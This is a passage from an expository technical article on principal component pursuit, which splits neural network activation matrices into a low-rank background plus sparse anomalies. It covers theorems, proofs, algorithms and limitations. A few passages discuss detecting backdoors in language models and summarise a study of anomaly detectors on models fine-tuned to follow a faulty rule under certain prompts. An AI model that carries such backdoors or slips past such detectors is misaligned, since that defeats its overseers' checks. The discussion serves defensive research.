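# Principal component pursuit on neural network activations: when shared background and rare anomalies can be separated

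## Activations as a matrix: shared background, rare anomalies and three meanings of "sparse"

Principal component pursuit (PCP) splits a matrix into two parts that add up to it. One part is low-rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. The other is sparse, meaning that almost all its entries are zero. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) named the method in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* and proved that it recovers both parts exactly under certain conditions. One of their applications was surveillance video. When the frames are stacked into a matrix, the low-rank part is the stationary scene and the sparse part is whatever moves across it.

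Neural networks produce large matrices too. When a language model reads a million words, its activations form a matrix with a million rows. One can try to split this matrix in the same way, into a background that most inputs share and rare departures from it that may deserve a closer look.

### From tokens to a matrix

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from the previous ones. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one place in the network.

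Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the natural place to look is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. Each token has one running vector. A layer reads from that vector through a linear projection, computes something, and adds its result back in; nothing disappears unless a later layer actively cancels it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

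h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_{k=1..ℓ} (Attn_k + MLP_k)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector. Attn_k is what layer k's attention module adds by moving information between tokens, and MLP_k is what that layer's multi-layer perceptron adds by working on each token separately. The vector's length, d, is the same at every layer. The models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) range from Pythia-70M, where d is 512, to Llama 3.1 70B, where d is 8,192.

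To build the activation matrix M, we run the model over N tokens and record one layer's vector for token i as row i. M has N rows and d columns. Each row represents one token in its context, and each column contains the values of one coordinate across all the tokens. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) arranges its data this way, with ten million rows per matrix.

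### Rank, principal components and one bad entry

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of row patterns from which one can build every row by scaling and adding. In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of a single pattern. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a unit vector that describes a pattern over the d coordinates. The matching u is a unit vector over the N tokens that gives how much of that pattern each token has. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the sizes of the pieces. The v's are perpendicular to one another, as are the u's. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

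Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts each column's mean and then applies this decomposition. The vector v₁ is then the first principal component, the direction along which the tokens vary most, and σ₁² divided by the sum of all the σ² is its share of the variance. Keeping only the first k pieces gives the rank-k matrix closest to M in squared error. Because the errors are squared, a few very large entries can distort the result.

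Take four tokens, four coordinates and a perfectly regular background, and then add 20 to the top left entry:

```
   background            with one gross entry
 1   1   1   1             21   1   1   1
-1  -1  -1  -1             -1  -1  -1  -1
 1   1   1   1              1   1   1   1
-1  -1  -1  -1             -1  -1  -1  -1
```

The background has rank 1, and its first principal component, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), explains all of the variance. After the change, the first component is about (0.99, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07), roughly 53 degrees from the original. It still explains 98% of the variance, so that usual summary statistic doesn't reveal the problem. The change also affects how the other tokens compare. Tokens 1 and 3 were identical in the background and opposite to tokens 2 and 4. Along the new component, the four tokens have scores of roughly 16.1, −6.2, −3.8 and −6.2, which puts token 3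 close to tokens 2 and 4 even though its row did not change. A larger error would turn the component further towards the first coordinate axis. Candès and colleagues note that, in general, a single grossly corrupted entry can move the estimate of the low-rank part arbitrarily far from the truth.

*Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2025) gives a sharper theory of this failure for large matrices. It considers a rank-1 signal of adjustable strength plus sparse noise, with only a handful of nonzero entries per row on average. When the noise is instead dense and homogeneous, there is a single critical strength above which the signal produces an eigenvalue separate from the rest and the top eigenvector, which PCA returns, starts to align with the signal. When the noise is sparse and its entries have a nonzero mean, the signal can produce a separate eigenvalue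 while the top eigenvector still follows the structure of the noise and has no overlap with the signal. The overlap then jumps from zero to a positive value at a higher critical strength.

Real activations resemble the toy example. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined, the first principal component accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They attribute this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Excluding the first position of every sequence reduces the share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B, so this fix doesn't work for every model.

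### The separation problem

In the toy matrix the repair is obvious by eye: subtract 20 from one corner and the rank falls back to 1. The separation problem asks for the same repair when nobody knows where the odd entries are, how many there are, how large they are, or what the background looks like. Given only M, find L and S such that

M = L + S

with L of low rank and S sparse. Counting alone makes this look hopeless, since L and S together have twice as many unknown entries as M has known ones. PCP picks one split out of the infinitely many by minimising a convex measure of the rank of L plus a weighted sum of the absolute values in S.

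In a network, L would be the common representation, the few directions along which nearly all tokens vary. S would hold candidates for unusual behaviour. One use would be detecting backdoors in a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input. If the trigger changes the activations and triggered inputs are rare, the change might appear in S without anyone having to guess the trigger.

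Related work gives reason for caution about what unusual-looking activations reveal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when one kind of name appeared in the prompt and to use a faulty rule when another kind did. They then fitted detectors to the activations from trusted, normal prompts and scored new prompts by how far their activations departed from these. The detectors separated normal from anomalous prompts well on some tasks, especially arithmetic ones. On the other tasks, the average detection scores for Llama 3.1 8B were all below 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Their setting was more favourable than PCP's in one way, since they had a trusted sample to learn "normal" from, but less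 favourable in another, since PCP needs anomalies to be rare and theirs were not.

Activation matrices are also not literally low-rank. Wang and colleagues measured effective rank, a soft count of the directions in use. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are divided by their sum, and it ranges from 1, if there is only one active direction, to d, if all directions are equally strong. Effective rank was about 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs and about 90% for the residual stream. These figures are compatible with a first component that holds 97% of the variance because Wang and colleagues excluded extremely large activations before measuring, and those activations produce the dominant component. Without them, what remains is a long tail of ordinary variation that is neither low-rank nor obviously sparse, and the equation M = L + S has no third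 term for it.

The low-variance tail also carries important information. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran models on the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages. At some layers of Qwen3-8B, two principal components carry 98% of the variance. A simple classifier given only those two components identifies a token's language no better than chance, but given everything else, it is right 96–99% of the time. Language is an ordinary property of a token, yet here it lies entirely outside the high-variance part. What remains after removing a strong background is therefore a mixture, and the anomalies still have to be identified within it.

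### Three ways to be sparse

So far, "sparse" has meant that most entries are zero. People who study neural networks more often apply the word to features, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. They don't specify the structure's shape. The simplest shape, and the one most methods assume, is a direction. For example, the network might represent "this text is in French" by adding some amount of a unit vector f, the feature direction, to the token's activation. If the feature has strength aᵢ on token i, it contributes aᵢf to row i. Its firing rate is the share of tokens on which aᵢ is not zero. A set of feature directions is called a dictionary, and a token's activation is then a weighted sum of dictionary directions.

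This gives three different things to count. A matrix is *entry-sparse* if few of its entries are nonzero, *row-sparse* if few of its rows (tokens) are nonzero, and *dictionary-sparse* if each token uses few features from some dictionary. Here is one of each, allowing that "few" is a generous word in a 4-by-4 matrix:

```
 entry-sparse        row-sparse         dictionary-sparse
 0  3  0  0          0  0  0  0           2   2   2   2
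 0  0  0  2          3 -1  2  5           3  -3   3  -3
 5  0  0  0          0  0  0  0           1   1  -1  -1
 0  0  4  0          0  0  0  0           4  -4  -4   4
```

The dictionary for the matrix on the right consists of four perpendicular unit vectors: f₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), f₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), f₃ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and f₄ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1). Its rows are 4f₁, 6f₂, 2f₃ and 8f₄, one feature per token. Counting all three matrices in all three ways gives:

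| Matrix | Nonzero entries | Nonzero rows | Features f₁–f₄ in use on each nonzero row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-sparse | 4 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Row-sparse | 4 of 16 | 1 of 4 | 4 |
| Dictionary-sparse | 16 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The dictionary-sparse matrix has no zero entries. The entry-sparse matrix has a nonzero entry in every token's row, and each row requires all four features. For example, its first row, (0, 3, 0, 0), equals 1.5f₁ − 1.5f₂ + 1.5f₃ − 1.5f₄. The row-sparse matrix has the same number of nonzero entries as the entry-sparse one, but they fill a single token's row. It therefore has rank 1 and would also qualify as a background.

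Only entry-sparsity depends on the choice of axes. The dictionary-sparse matrix becomes diagonal, with entries 4, 6, 2 and 8, when measured along f₁ to f₄ instead of the original coordinates. The same rotation makes every entry of the entry-sparse matrix nonzero. Rotation changes neither a matrix's rank nor its number of nonzero rows. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate it, together with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. In their idealised account, nothing in the architecture makes a feature line up with a coordinate, although trained models do have a few fixed coordinates that carry massive activations. PCP penalises the entries of S one by one in the coordinates of M. An anomaly that is rare among tokens but has a direction spread across all d coordinates therefore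 takes d nonzero entries in S to represent each time it occurs.

### Where a dictionary comes from

The researcher doesn't know f₁ to f₄ in advance, and usually finds a dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active units. In the notation of *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), an encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ is a nonlinear function, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each number in z is a latent. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ close to x while keeping most latents at zero, either with a penalty on the sum of the latents or with TopK, a rule that keeps only the k largest. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) explains that each column of W_dec can be read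 as a feature direction, and the matching latent as the feature's strength on that token. In Delisle and Tan's set-up for GPT-2, 768 coordinates become 3,072 latents, of which at most 64 are active on any token. The sparsity rule distinguishes an SAE from PCA. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, notes that if the encoder and decoder are both linear, PCA already achieves the lowest reconstruction error.

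An SAE's dictionary is an estimate that is not very stable across training runs. When Delisle and Tan retrained their SAEs from different random starting points, only 44–68% of the features had a close match in another run. With 64 active latents, their standard SAEs also left 12–33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. An activation is therefore "dictionary-sparse" only relative to a particular dictionary, and the available dictionaries are approximate.

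"Dense", like "sparse", can describe either firing rate or direction. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Mathematicians call a vector dense if few of its coordinates are zero. The two properties are independent, and their product is what matters for PCP. If a feature fires on a share p of the tokens and its direction has s nonzero coordinates out of d, it fills a share p·s/d of the matrix. With the 768 coordinates of GPT-2, a feature that fires on half of all tokens along a single coordinate fills 0.065% of the entries. A feature that fires on only one token in a thousand, but whose direction involves every coordinate, fills more of the matrix, at 0.1%.

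## What principal component pursuit guarantees when errors are scattered at random

Whether PCP comes with a guarantee depends on the rank of the background, how evenly the background spreads over tokens and coordinates, the share of the matrix that S fills, and how the nonzero entries of S are arranged. The best-known theorem assumes the arrangement is random, which lets it tolerate a very large number of errors.

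### The program

PCP solves

minimise ‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M

Here ‖L‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of L's singular values, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of S's entries. The number λ sets the weight of ‖S‖₁ relative to ‖L‖\*. Ideally, we would minimise the rank of L and the number of nonzero entries in S, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that. Replacing the rank with ‖L‖\* and the number of nonzero entries with ‖S‖₁ makes the problem convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

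In the 4-by-4 example from the previous section, the background has one nonzero singular value, 4, and the corner entry contains an extra 20. With λ = 1/√4 = 0.5, leaving the whole matrix in L gives an objective of 24, its nuclear norm. Putting everything in S gives 0.5 × 36 = 18, and moving only the extra 20 into S gives 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14. The correct split has the lowest objective of the three, though this doesn't yet show that it beats every other split.

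### Incoherence

Some matrices have no correct split. For example, a matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank 1 and is as sparse as a nonzero matrix can be, so it could belong entirely to L or entirely to S. Candès and colleagues exclude such backgrounds with a condition called incoherence.

Write the true background as L₀ = UΣVᵀ, where r is its rank, U has one row per token and V has one row per coordinate. The squared length of row i of U measures how much token i contributes to the background's r patterns, whatever their singular values. These squared lengths add up to r, so their average is r/N. In the same way, the squared lengths of V's rows average r/d. The background is incoherent with parameter μ if

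- every row of U has squared length at most μr/N,
- every row of V has squared length at most μr/d, and
- every entry of UVᵀ has absolute value at most √(μr/(Nd)).

The parameter μ can't be less than 1, because a maximum can't be less than an average. The toy background has μ = 1, the ideal value. For a 4-by-4 matrix with a single nonzero entry, the conditions on U and V require μ to be at least 4, and the condition on their product requires it to be at least 16.

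The product condition is the hardest to interpret. Each entry of UVᵀ is the inner product of a token's row of U and a coordinate's row of V, so the condition limits how closely the two rows can align. Vaswani, Bouwmans and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Subspace Learning* that this limit is stricter by a factor of √r than the one implied by the other two conditions. Suppose that the tokens fall into r equal groups and that each group uses its own block of coordinates, with equal values throughout the block. This background satisfies the first two conditions with μ = 1, the smallest possible value, but the third requires μ = r.

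Chen (2013), in *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion*, calls the product condition restrictive and unintuitive, and proves that it is unnecessary for the related problem of filling in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix. For separating a low-rank matrix from a sparse one, Chen shows that every polynomial-time algorithm, not just PCP, needs the condition if the Planted Clique conjecture holds. According to that conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a small group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a large random graph.

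### The theorem

For an activation matrix with at least as many tokens as coordinates, Theorem 1.1 of Candès and colleagues reads as follows. Suppose that L₀ satisfies all three incoherence conditions with parameter μ, and that the support of S₀, the set of positions where it is nonzero, is equally likely to be any set of m positions. Then PCP with λ = 1/√N returns exactly L₀ and S₀ with probability at least 1 − cN⁻¹⁰, provided that

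rank(L₀) ≤ ρ_r · d / (μ (log N)²) and m ≤ ρ_s · N · d

The constants c, ρ_r and ρ_s are positive and don't depend on the matrix. The paper doesn't give their values. If there are more coordinates than tokens, N and d swap places in the probability, the rank bound and λ.

Only the positions of the errors are random. The errors can have any size and any pattern of signs. One fixes an arbitrary matrix of potential errors, which may even depend on L₀, then draws the positions at random and sets every other entry to zero. The background can also have any singular values. The user doesn't need to know its rank or the number of errors, and λ depends only on the size of the matrix. The proof allows a range of values for λ, and Candès and colleagues chose a simple one. In practice they treat it as a rule of thumb and suggest a larger λ when S is known to be very sparse.

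An earlier theorem about the same program needed more randomness. *Robust Principal Component Analysis: Exact Recovery of Corrupted Low-Rank Matrices via Convex Optimization* (Wright, Ganesh and colleagues, 2009) assumed that the background's singular vectors pointed in uniformly random directions and that each error was independently positive or negative with equal probability. Under those assumptions the permitted rank was larger, a constant times n/log n for an n-by-n matrix. Theorem 1.1 allows any incoherent background and drops the assumption about signs, but it still assumes that the errors' positions are uniformly random. So does *Beyond Low-rankness* (2025), which modifies the nuclear norm to exploit smoothness in the data and has a rank bound of the same form. The next section covers conditions that involve no randomness but tolerate fewer errors.

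In a realistic case with N = 100,000 tokens from a layer with d = 2,304 coordinates, λ is about 0.0032. The natural logarithm of N is about 11.5, so d/(log N)² is about 17. Even if the background were perfectly spread (μ = 1) and the unknown constant ρ_r were 1, the theorem would cover only ranks up to 17. With μ = 2 the limit is 8, and for the background made of separate blocks, where μ equals the rank, it is 4. Collecting more tokens lowers the limit, because N enters the bound only through the logarithm in the denominator. With ten million tokens, the limit for μ = 1 falls from 17 to 8. By comparison, the 90% effective rank that Wang and colleagues measured in residual streams would be about 2,000 in a layer this wide.

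The bound on errors looks much looser, because it allows errors in a fixed share of all 230 million entries. But the guarantee assumes that every set of error positions of a given size is equally likely. If 1% of the entries were errors, a typical token would have about 23 of them, in coordinates unrelated to those of any other token's errors.

### How a certificate proves that the split is right

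Since the two parts must add up to M, any other split has the form (L₀ + H, S₀ − H) for some nonzero matrix H. The proof must show that every such split has a higher objective value than (L₀, S₀).

Both norms have kinks, so the proof uses subgradients instead of ordinary derivatives. A subgradient is the slope of a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, that touches a convex function at a given point and never rises above it. The absolute value function has slope 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. At zero, any slope between −1 and 1 is a subgradient. Since ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S, every subgradient at S₀ has the form sgn(S₀) + F. The matrix sgn(S₀) contains the signs of the errors, and F is zero at the errors and lies between −1 and 1 elsewhere.

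Similarly, the subgradients of the nuclear norm at L₀ have the form UVᵀ + W. The rows and columns of W are perpendicular to those of L₀ (UᵀW = 0 and WV = 0), and its largest singular value is at most 1.

Now suppose that one matrix Λ fits both descriptions:

Λ = UVᵀ + W = λ(sgn(S₀) + F)

Suppose also that the inequalities are strict, so that the largest singular value of W and the largest entry of F in absolute value are both below 1. When we move H from S to L, the linear part of the change in the nuclear norm cancels the linear part of the change in the λ‖S‖₁ term, because both have the same slope Λ. What remains is an increase in cost. Lemma 2.4 of Candès and colleagues gives a lower bound for it:

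(1 − β)(‖H outside T‖\* + λ‖H off the support‖₁)

Here β is the larger of the two maxima above. T, the tangent space at L₀, is the space of matrices UXᵀ + YVᵀ, and "H outside T" is the part of H perpendicular to T. The increase is positive unless H lies entirely both in T and on the support. If no nonzero matrix does both, L₀ and S₀ are the unique solution. The matrix W, or equivalently Λ, is the dual certificate.

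For the toy matrix we can write a certificate down. With λ = 0.5, Λ must equal 0.5 at the corrupted corner and stay strictly between −0.5 and 0.5 everywhere else. This matrix, rounded to two decimals, does so:

```
 0.50   0.17   0.17   0.17
-0.17  -0.28  -0.28  -0.28
 0.17   0.28   0.28   0.28
-0.17  -0.28  -0.28  -0.28
```

Subtracting UVᵀ, whose entries are all ±0.25, leaves a W whose largest singular value is 1/3, so PCP recovers the toy background exactly. The calculation uses only the error's sign and position, so an error of 20 million would give the same result as 20. In a matrix this small, the sign can still matter. With −20 in the corner, the largest singular value of W must be exactly 1. The correct split is still optimal then, but the lemma no longer proves that it is the only optimum.

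### Building the certificate for a large matrix

Candès and colleagues show that a certificate exists with high probability when the matrix is large. They first allow Λ to miss its target values on the support by a small amount, provided the other inequalities hold with some margin. They then build W as the sum of two pieces, one that produces the right signs on the support and one that cancels UVᵀ there.

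The piece for the signs is the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries among all matrices that are perpendicular to T and equal λ·sgn(S₀) on the support. Such a matrix exists because randomly scattered positions overlap little with the matrices in T when the background is incoherent. Its largest singular value must also be small. A matrix with random signs in a share ρ of its positions has largest singular value at most about 4√(Nρ), and multiplying by λ = 1/√N gives 4√ρ. This is below any required threshold if ρ is a small enough constant, which explains the choice of λ and why the theorem tolerates a fixed share of errors.

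The piece of W that cancels UVᵀ at the errors comes from the "golfing scheme", a technique David Gross invented for a problem in quantum physics. The scheme builds a matrix Y that is zero at every error and whose part in T is almost exactly UVᵀ. The part of Y outside T is then the required piece of W, because adding it to UVᵀ gives approximately Y, which is zero at the errors.

1. Divide the uncorrupted positions into about 2 log N random batches, which may overlap. Start with Y = 0.
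2. Compute the remainder, UVᵀ minus the part of Y in T.
3. Keep only the remainder's entries in the next batch, scale them up to compensate for the missing ones, and add them to Y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batches run out.

Each stroke shrinks the remainder by at least a factor of e, about 2.7, so after all the strokes it is negligible. The proof can treat each batch as a fresh random sample because the batch is independent of the remainder it corrects. This step depends most directly on the errors being in random positions. An adversary who knew the background could place the errors so that the uncorrupted entries were unrepresentative of it.

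The proof uses incoherence in two ways. First, the conditions on U and V ensure that a random sample of entries is representative of a matrix in T, provided that the sample contains at least about μr log N/d of all positions. With about 2 log N batches, each contains roughly 1/(2 log N) of the positions. Requiring each batch to be large enough therefore limits μr(log N)²/d, which is the theorem's rank bound. Second, the product condition keeps the entries of UVᵀ small at the start, so that the entries of Y stay well below λ at the uncorrupted positions.

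The argument so far assumes that the errors have random signs. If every error were positive, the sign matrix would have a singular value of about ρ√(Nd), and the estimate of 4√(Nρ) would fail. Candès and colleagues remove this assumption by starting with errors of random sign at density 2ρ and deleting those that don't have the desired sign. The remaining errors have the desired signs, random positions and density ρ. Deleting errors can't turn a success into a failure. If another split of the thinned matrix had an objective no higher than the true split's, adding the deleted errors back to its S would give a split of the original matrix with the same property, so recovery would have failed there too. Allowing arbitrary signs therefore reduces the permitted density by at most half.

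### What the 2009 experiments found

Candès and colleagues tested the theorem on square n-by-n matrices. They multiplied two random Gaussian matrices to make a background of rank 0.05n, then added errors of +1 or −1 to a random 10% of the entries. The last column below adds the rank the theorem would cover if μ and ρ_r were both 1.

| n | Rank of background | Errors | Relative error in L | Time (seconds) | n/(log n)² |
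|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 | 12.9 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100,000 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 13.7 | 21.0 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 400,000 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 64.5 | 34.6 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 900,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 191.0 | 46.8 |

PCP found the correct rank and number of errors every time, and the remaining discrepancy is about what one expects when an iterative solver stops early. The ranks it recovered are two to three times those in the last column, so PCP may still work on the activation matrix above the limit of 17.

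They then mapped where PCP fails for n = 400. For each combination of rank and error density, they generated ten matrices and counted a recovery as correct if the relative error in L was at most 10⁻³. PCP succeeded over a large region, including cases where the error matrix was 20 times as large as the background in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). The region was slightly larger when each error had the same sign as the background entry beneath it, although such errors might seem harder to spot. When the solver was given the positions of the bad entries and only had to fill them in, it succeeded over a much wider region. Not knowing the positions therefore makes recovery noticeably harder, even though the best guarantees for the two problems permit ranks of the same order.

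Unlike the random matrices, which were built to meet the theorem's assumptions, the surveillance videos violated them. One video had 200 frames from an airport, each with 25,344 pixels. Each pedestrian covered a connected patch of pixels and moved smoothly from frame to frame, so the errors were far from uniformly scattered. Candès and colleagues noted that the theorem gave no guarantee here, but PCP still put the airport hall in L and the moving pedestrians in S. It worked similarly well on video of a lobby whose lighting changed and on photographs of faces, where S picked up shadows and reflections.

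One person in the airport stood still throughout the video, and PCP put that person in the background, which is correct given the model. Vaswani and colleagues explain that an object that never moves or changes produces a foreground of rank 1, which can't be distinguished from background using the data alone. If the object stays still for a fraction b of the frames and then moves, the foreground's rank is roughly 1/b, and the problem is still ambiguous if that is lower than the background's rank. PCP detects departures from what is common in the data, so it can't detect something unusual that is present in every row.

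### The algorithm and its cost

Standard solvers for convex programs become impractical at around n = 100. Candès and colleagues use a method that alternates between the two parts. It relies on an operation called soft thresholding, which moves a number towards zero by a fixed amount t and sets it to zero if its absolute value is below t. Besides L and S, the method keeps a matrix Y that accumulates the remaining mismatch. Starting from S = Y = 0 and a step parameter β > 0, it repeats three updates:

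1. Compute the SVD of M − S + Y/β, soft-threshold the singular values by 1/β, and call the result L.
2. Soft-threshold every entry of M − L + Y/β by λ/β, and call the result S.
3. Add β(M − L − S) to Y.

The first update removes weak patterns, which lowers the rank of L. The second removes small entries, which makes S sparse. The third pushes L + S towards M. The 2009 preprint misprints the thresholds as β and λβ and has a wrong sign in the first update. The corrected thresholds and sign used here come from minimising the function that the preprint starts from. The method stops when the Frobenius norm of M − L − S falls below 10⁻⁷ times that of M.

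Computing the SVD takes nearly all of the time. The random matrices in the table needed only 16 or 17 SVDs, but the airport video took 806 iterations and about 43 minutes on a desktop computer of the time. Candès and colleagues suggest that real data may take longer because they deviate from the ideal model. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that each iteration typically takes on the order of Nd² operations. For 100,000 tokens and 2,304 coordinates, that is about 5 × 10¹¹ operations, which current hardware can easily handle. Each of the four matrices takes just under a gigabyte at 32-bit precision.

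Faster methods are nonconvex. Vaswani and colleagues describe AltProj, which alternates between low-rank and sparse approximations. Its total running time is of order Ndr² log(1/ε) for accuracy ε, compared with Nd²/ε for typical PCP solvers. Its proof of correctness assumes a limit on the share of errors in every row and column. *Robust Principal Component Analysis via ℓ₀ Alternating Minimization* (2026) presents a method that keeps or discards each entry of S instead of shrinking it, and limits the rank of L directly. In tests on synthetic data, images and video, this method beat existing convex and nonconvex methods, most clearly at finding which entries were errors. A researcher who mainly wants to locate anomalies may therefore do better with a nonconvex method, but Theorem 1.1 applies only to the solution of the convex program.

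### Adding noise

The exact equation M = L + S leaves no room for the long tail of ordinary variation in real activations. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, add a third term Z₀, so that M = L₀ + S₀ + Z₀. They assume only that its Frobenius norm is at most some known number δ. Their program minimises the same cost as PCP but lets L + S differ from M by up to δ:

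minimise ‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to ‖M − L − S‖_F ≤ δ

Under the conditions of Theorem 1.1, they prove that with high probability

‖L̂ − L₀‖²_F + ‖Ŝ − S₀‖²_F ≤ C · N · d · δ²

where L̂ and Ŝ are the program's answers and C is a constant. The error shrinks to zero with the noise, so a tiny violation of the exact model can't ruin the result. But the multiplier is enormous. For 100,000 tokens and 2,304 coordinates, √(Nd) is about 15,000. If the noise had 1% of the norm of the background and C were 1, the bound would permit an error about 150 times as large as the background itself. Returning zero for L would be more accurate than that.

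The program does much better in simulations. Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the entries of 200-by-200 matrices of rank 10 and added Gaussian noise. The program's typical error was only about twice that of an idealised method given the positions of the corrupted entries and the background's row and column spaces. They concluded that their error bound is too loose by a factor of about n.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Convex and Nonconvex Optimization in Robust PCA*, closed most of this gap for one kind of noise. If each entry of an n-by-n matrix has independent noise of standard deviation σ, the older bound on the error in L is of order σn², whereas a method given S₀ would achieve σ√(nr). For a closely related convex program, Chen and colleagues prove an error of about σ√(nr). They assume that the background has constant rank and singular values of similar size, that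 the share of errors is at most a small constant divided by log n, and that the errors have random signs. They note that the proof in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* also relies on random signs, although its theorem doesn't mention them.

Neither result fits activations well. The leftover variation in a network isn't independent across coordinates, and Holmström and colleagues found that it can contain something as structured as the language of the text. The sharper theorem excludes such noise, and the bound in the theorem that permits it is too loose to be useful. We therefore need experiments to learn how well the noisy program separates real activations.

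### What ordinary PCA already sees

PCP is only worth its cost if ordinary PCA would miss the background. For one simple case, Adomaityte and colleagues give exact formulas for the two critical strengths mentioned in the previous section. The signal is (θ/N)xxᵀ, where the entries of x have mean 0 and variance 1 and θ is the strength. The noise is a symmetric matrix with exactly c ones in each row, at random positions, and zeros elsewhere. The signal gains a separate eigenvalue at θ_b and takes over the top eigenvector at θ_crit:

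θ_b = (c − 2)/√(c − 1) and θ_crit = c(c − 2)/(c − 1)

Between the two, the noise still has a larger eigenvalue, equal to c. It exists because all the noise entries are positive, so on average they add the same small amount to every entry of the matrix, which is a rank-1 pattern.

With c = 4, the thresholds are about 1.15 and 2.67. As θ rises from the first to the second, the squared overlap between the signal and the *second* eigenvector grows from 0 to 0.6 (1 is perfect agreement). The overlap with the top eigenvector stays at 0 until θ passes 2.67, then jumps to 0.6. Between the two thresholds, PCA therefore finds the signal only if it keeps the second component. Even at θ = 5, the squared overlap with the top eigenvector is about 0.86, so PCA recovers the direction only approximately.

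These matrices have only c errors per row however large N becomes, so the fraction of entries with errors tends to zero, far below what Theorem 1.1 allows. The theorem also requires no minimum signal strength, because the certificate depends on the background's singular vectors, not its singular values. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because in a symmetric matrix each error determines the position of another. But for a large matrix of the same kind with independently placed errors, it would guarantee exact recovery at θ = 0.1 as well as at θ = 5.

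## When a split into low-rank and sparse parts is unique

Anomalies are unlikely to occur at random positions in the activation matrix M. A feature that fires on a few tokens changes the same coordinates each time, and an attacker may be able to choose where a backdoor shows up. For such patterns, we need to know whether M determines L and S, since otherwise no method can recover them. If it does, we still need to know whether PCP finds them. PCP always returns some split, so its output alone doesn't show that the split is unique.

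### Two ways to lose the background

A background with a single nonzero entry looks just like an anomaly. With λ = 0.5, PCP puts the entry in S, where it adds half as much to the objective as it would in L, so the background is lost. Tanner, Thompson and Vary (2018) note in *Matrix rigidity and the ill-posedness of Robust PCA and matrix completion* that two nonzero entries in different rows and columns are ambiguous too. Both can go into L, both into S, or one into each.

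A well-spread background can also get lost, if the errors fill a column and cancel the background there:

```
   background            errors               M
 1   1   1   1         -1  0  0  0       0   1   1   1
-1  -1  -1  -1          1  0  0  0       0  -1  -1  -1
 1   1   1   1         -1  0  0  0       0   1   1   1
-1  -1  -1  -1          1  0  0  0       0  -1  -1  -1
```

M has rank 1, so L = M with no errors is a simpler explanation than the true one. PCP returns this split because its objective value is 2√3 ≈ 3.5, compared with 6 for the true split. Candès and colleagues remark that no method could recover the original parts in such a case. The background here has μ = 1, so incoherence alone doesn't guarantee its recovery. Vaswani and colleagues note that errors confined to the same s coordinates at every token form a matrix of rank at most s, so they may be mistaken for background,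 like the motionless person in the airport video.

Minimising rank and error count directly has a further problem, which is that a best split may not exist. Tanner and colleagues' smallest example asks for a rank-1 background and one error that together come as close as possible to

```
 0  1  1
 1  0  0
 1  0  0
```

The 3 × 3 matrix with rows (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) can't be written as a rank-1 matrix L plus a matrix S with a single nonzero entry, but such sums can come arbitrarily close to it. If L has 1/ε in the top left corner, ε in the four bottom right entries and ones elsewhere, it has rank 1, and setting the corner of S to −1/ε brings L + S within 2ε of the original matrix. As ε shrinks to zero, both L and S grow without bound. Tanner and colleagues prove that this happens for a wide range of ranks, error counts and matrix sizes, and show that several nonconvex algorithms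 diverge on such matrices. PCP can't diverge this way because it penalizes the size of both parts. On this matrix, with λ = 1/√3, it puts all four ones in S.

### Tangent spaces

In *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009) start with the easier question of whether the split is unique when we already know which positions the errors occupy and which row and column patterns the background uses.

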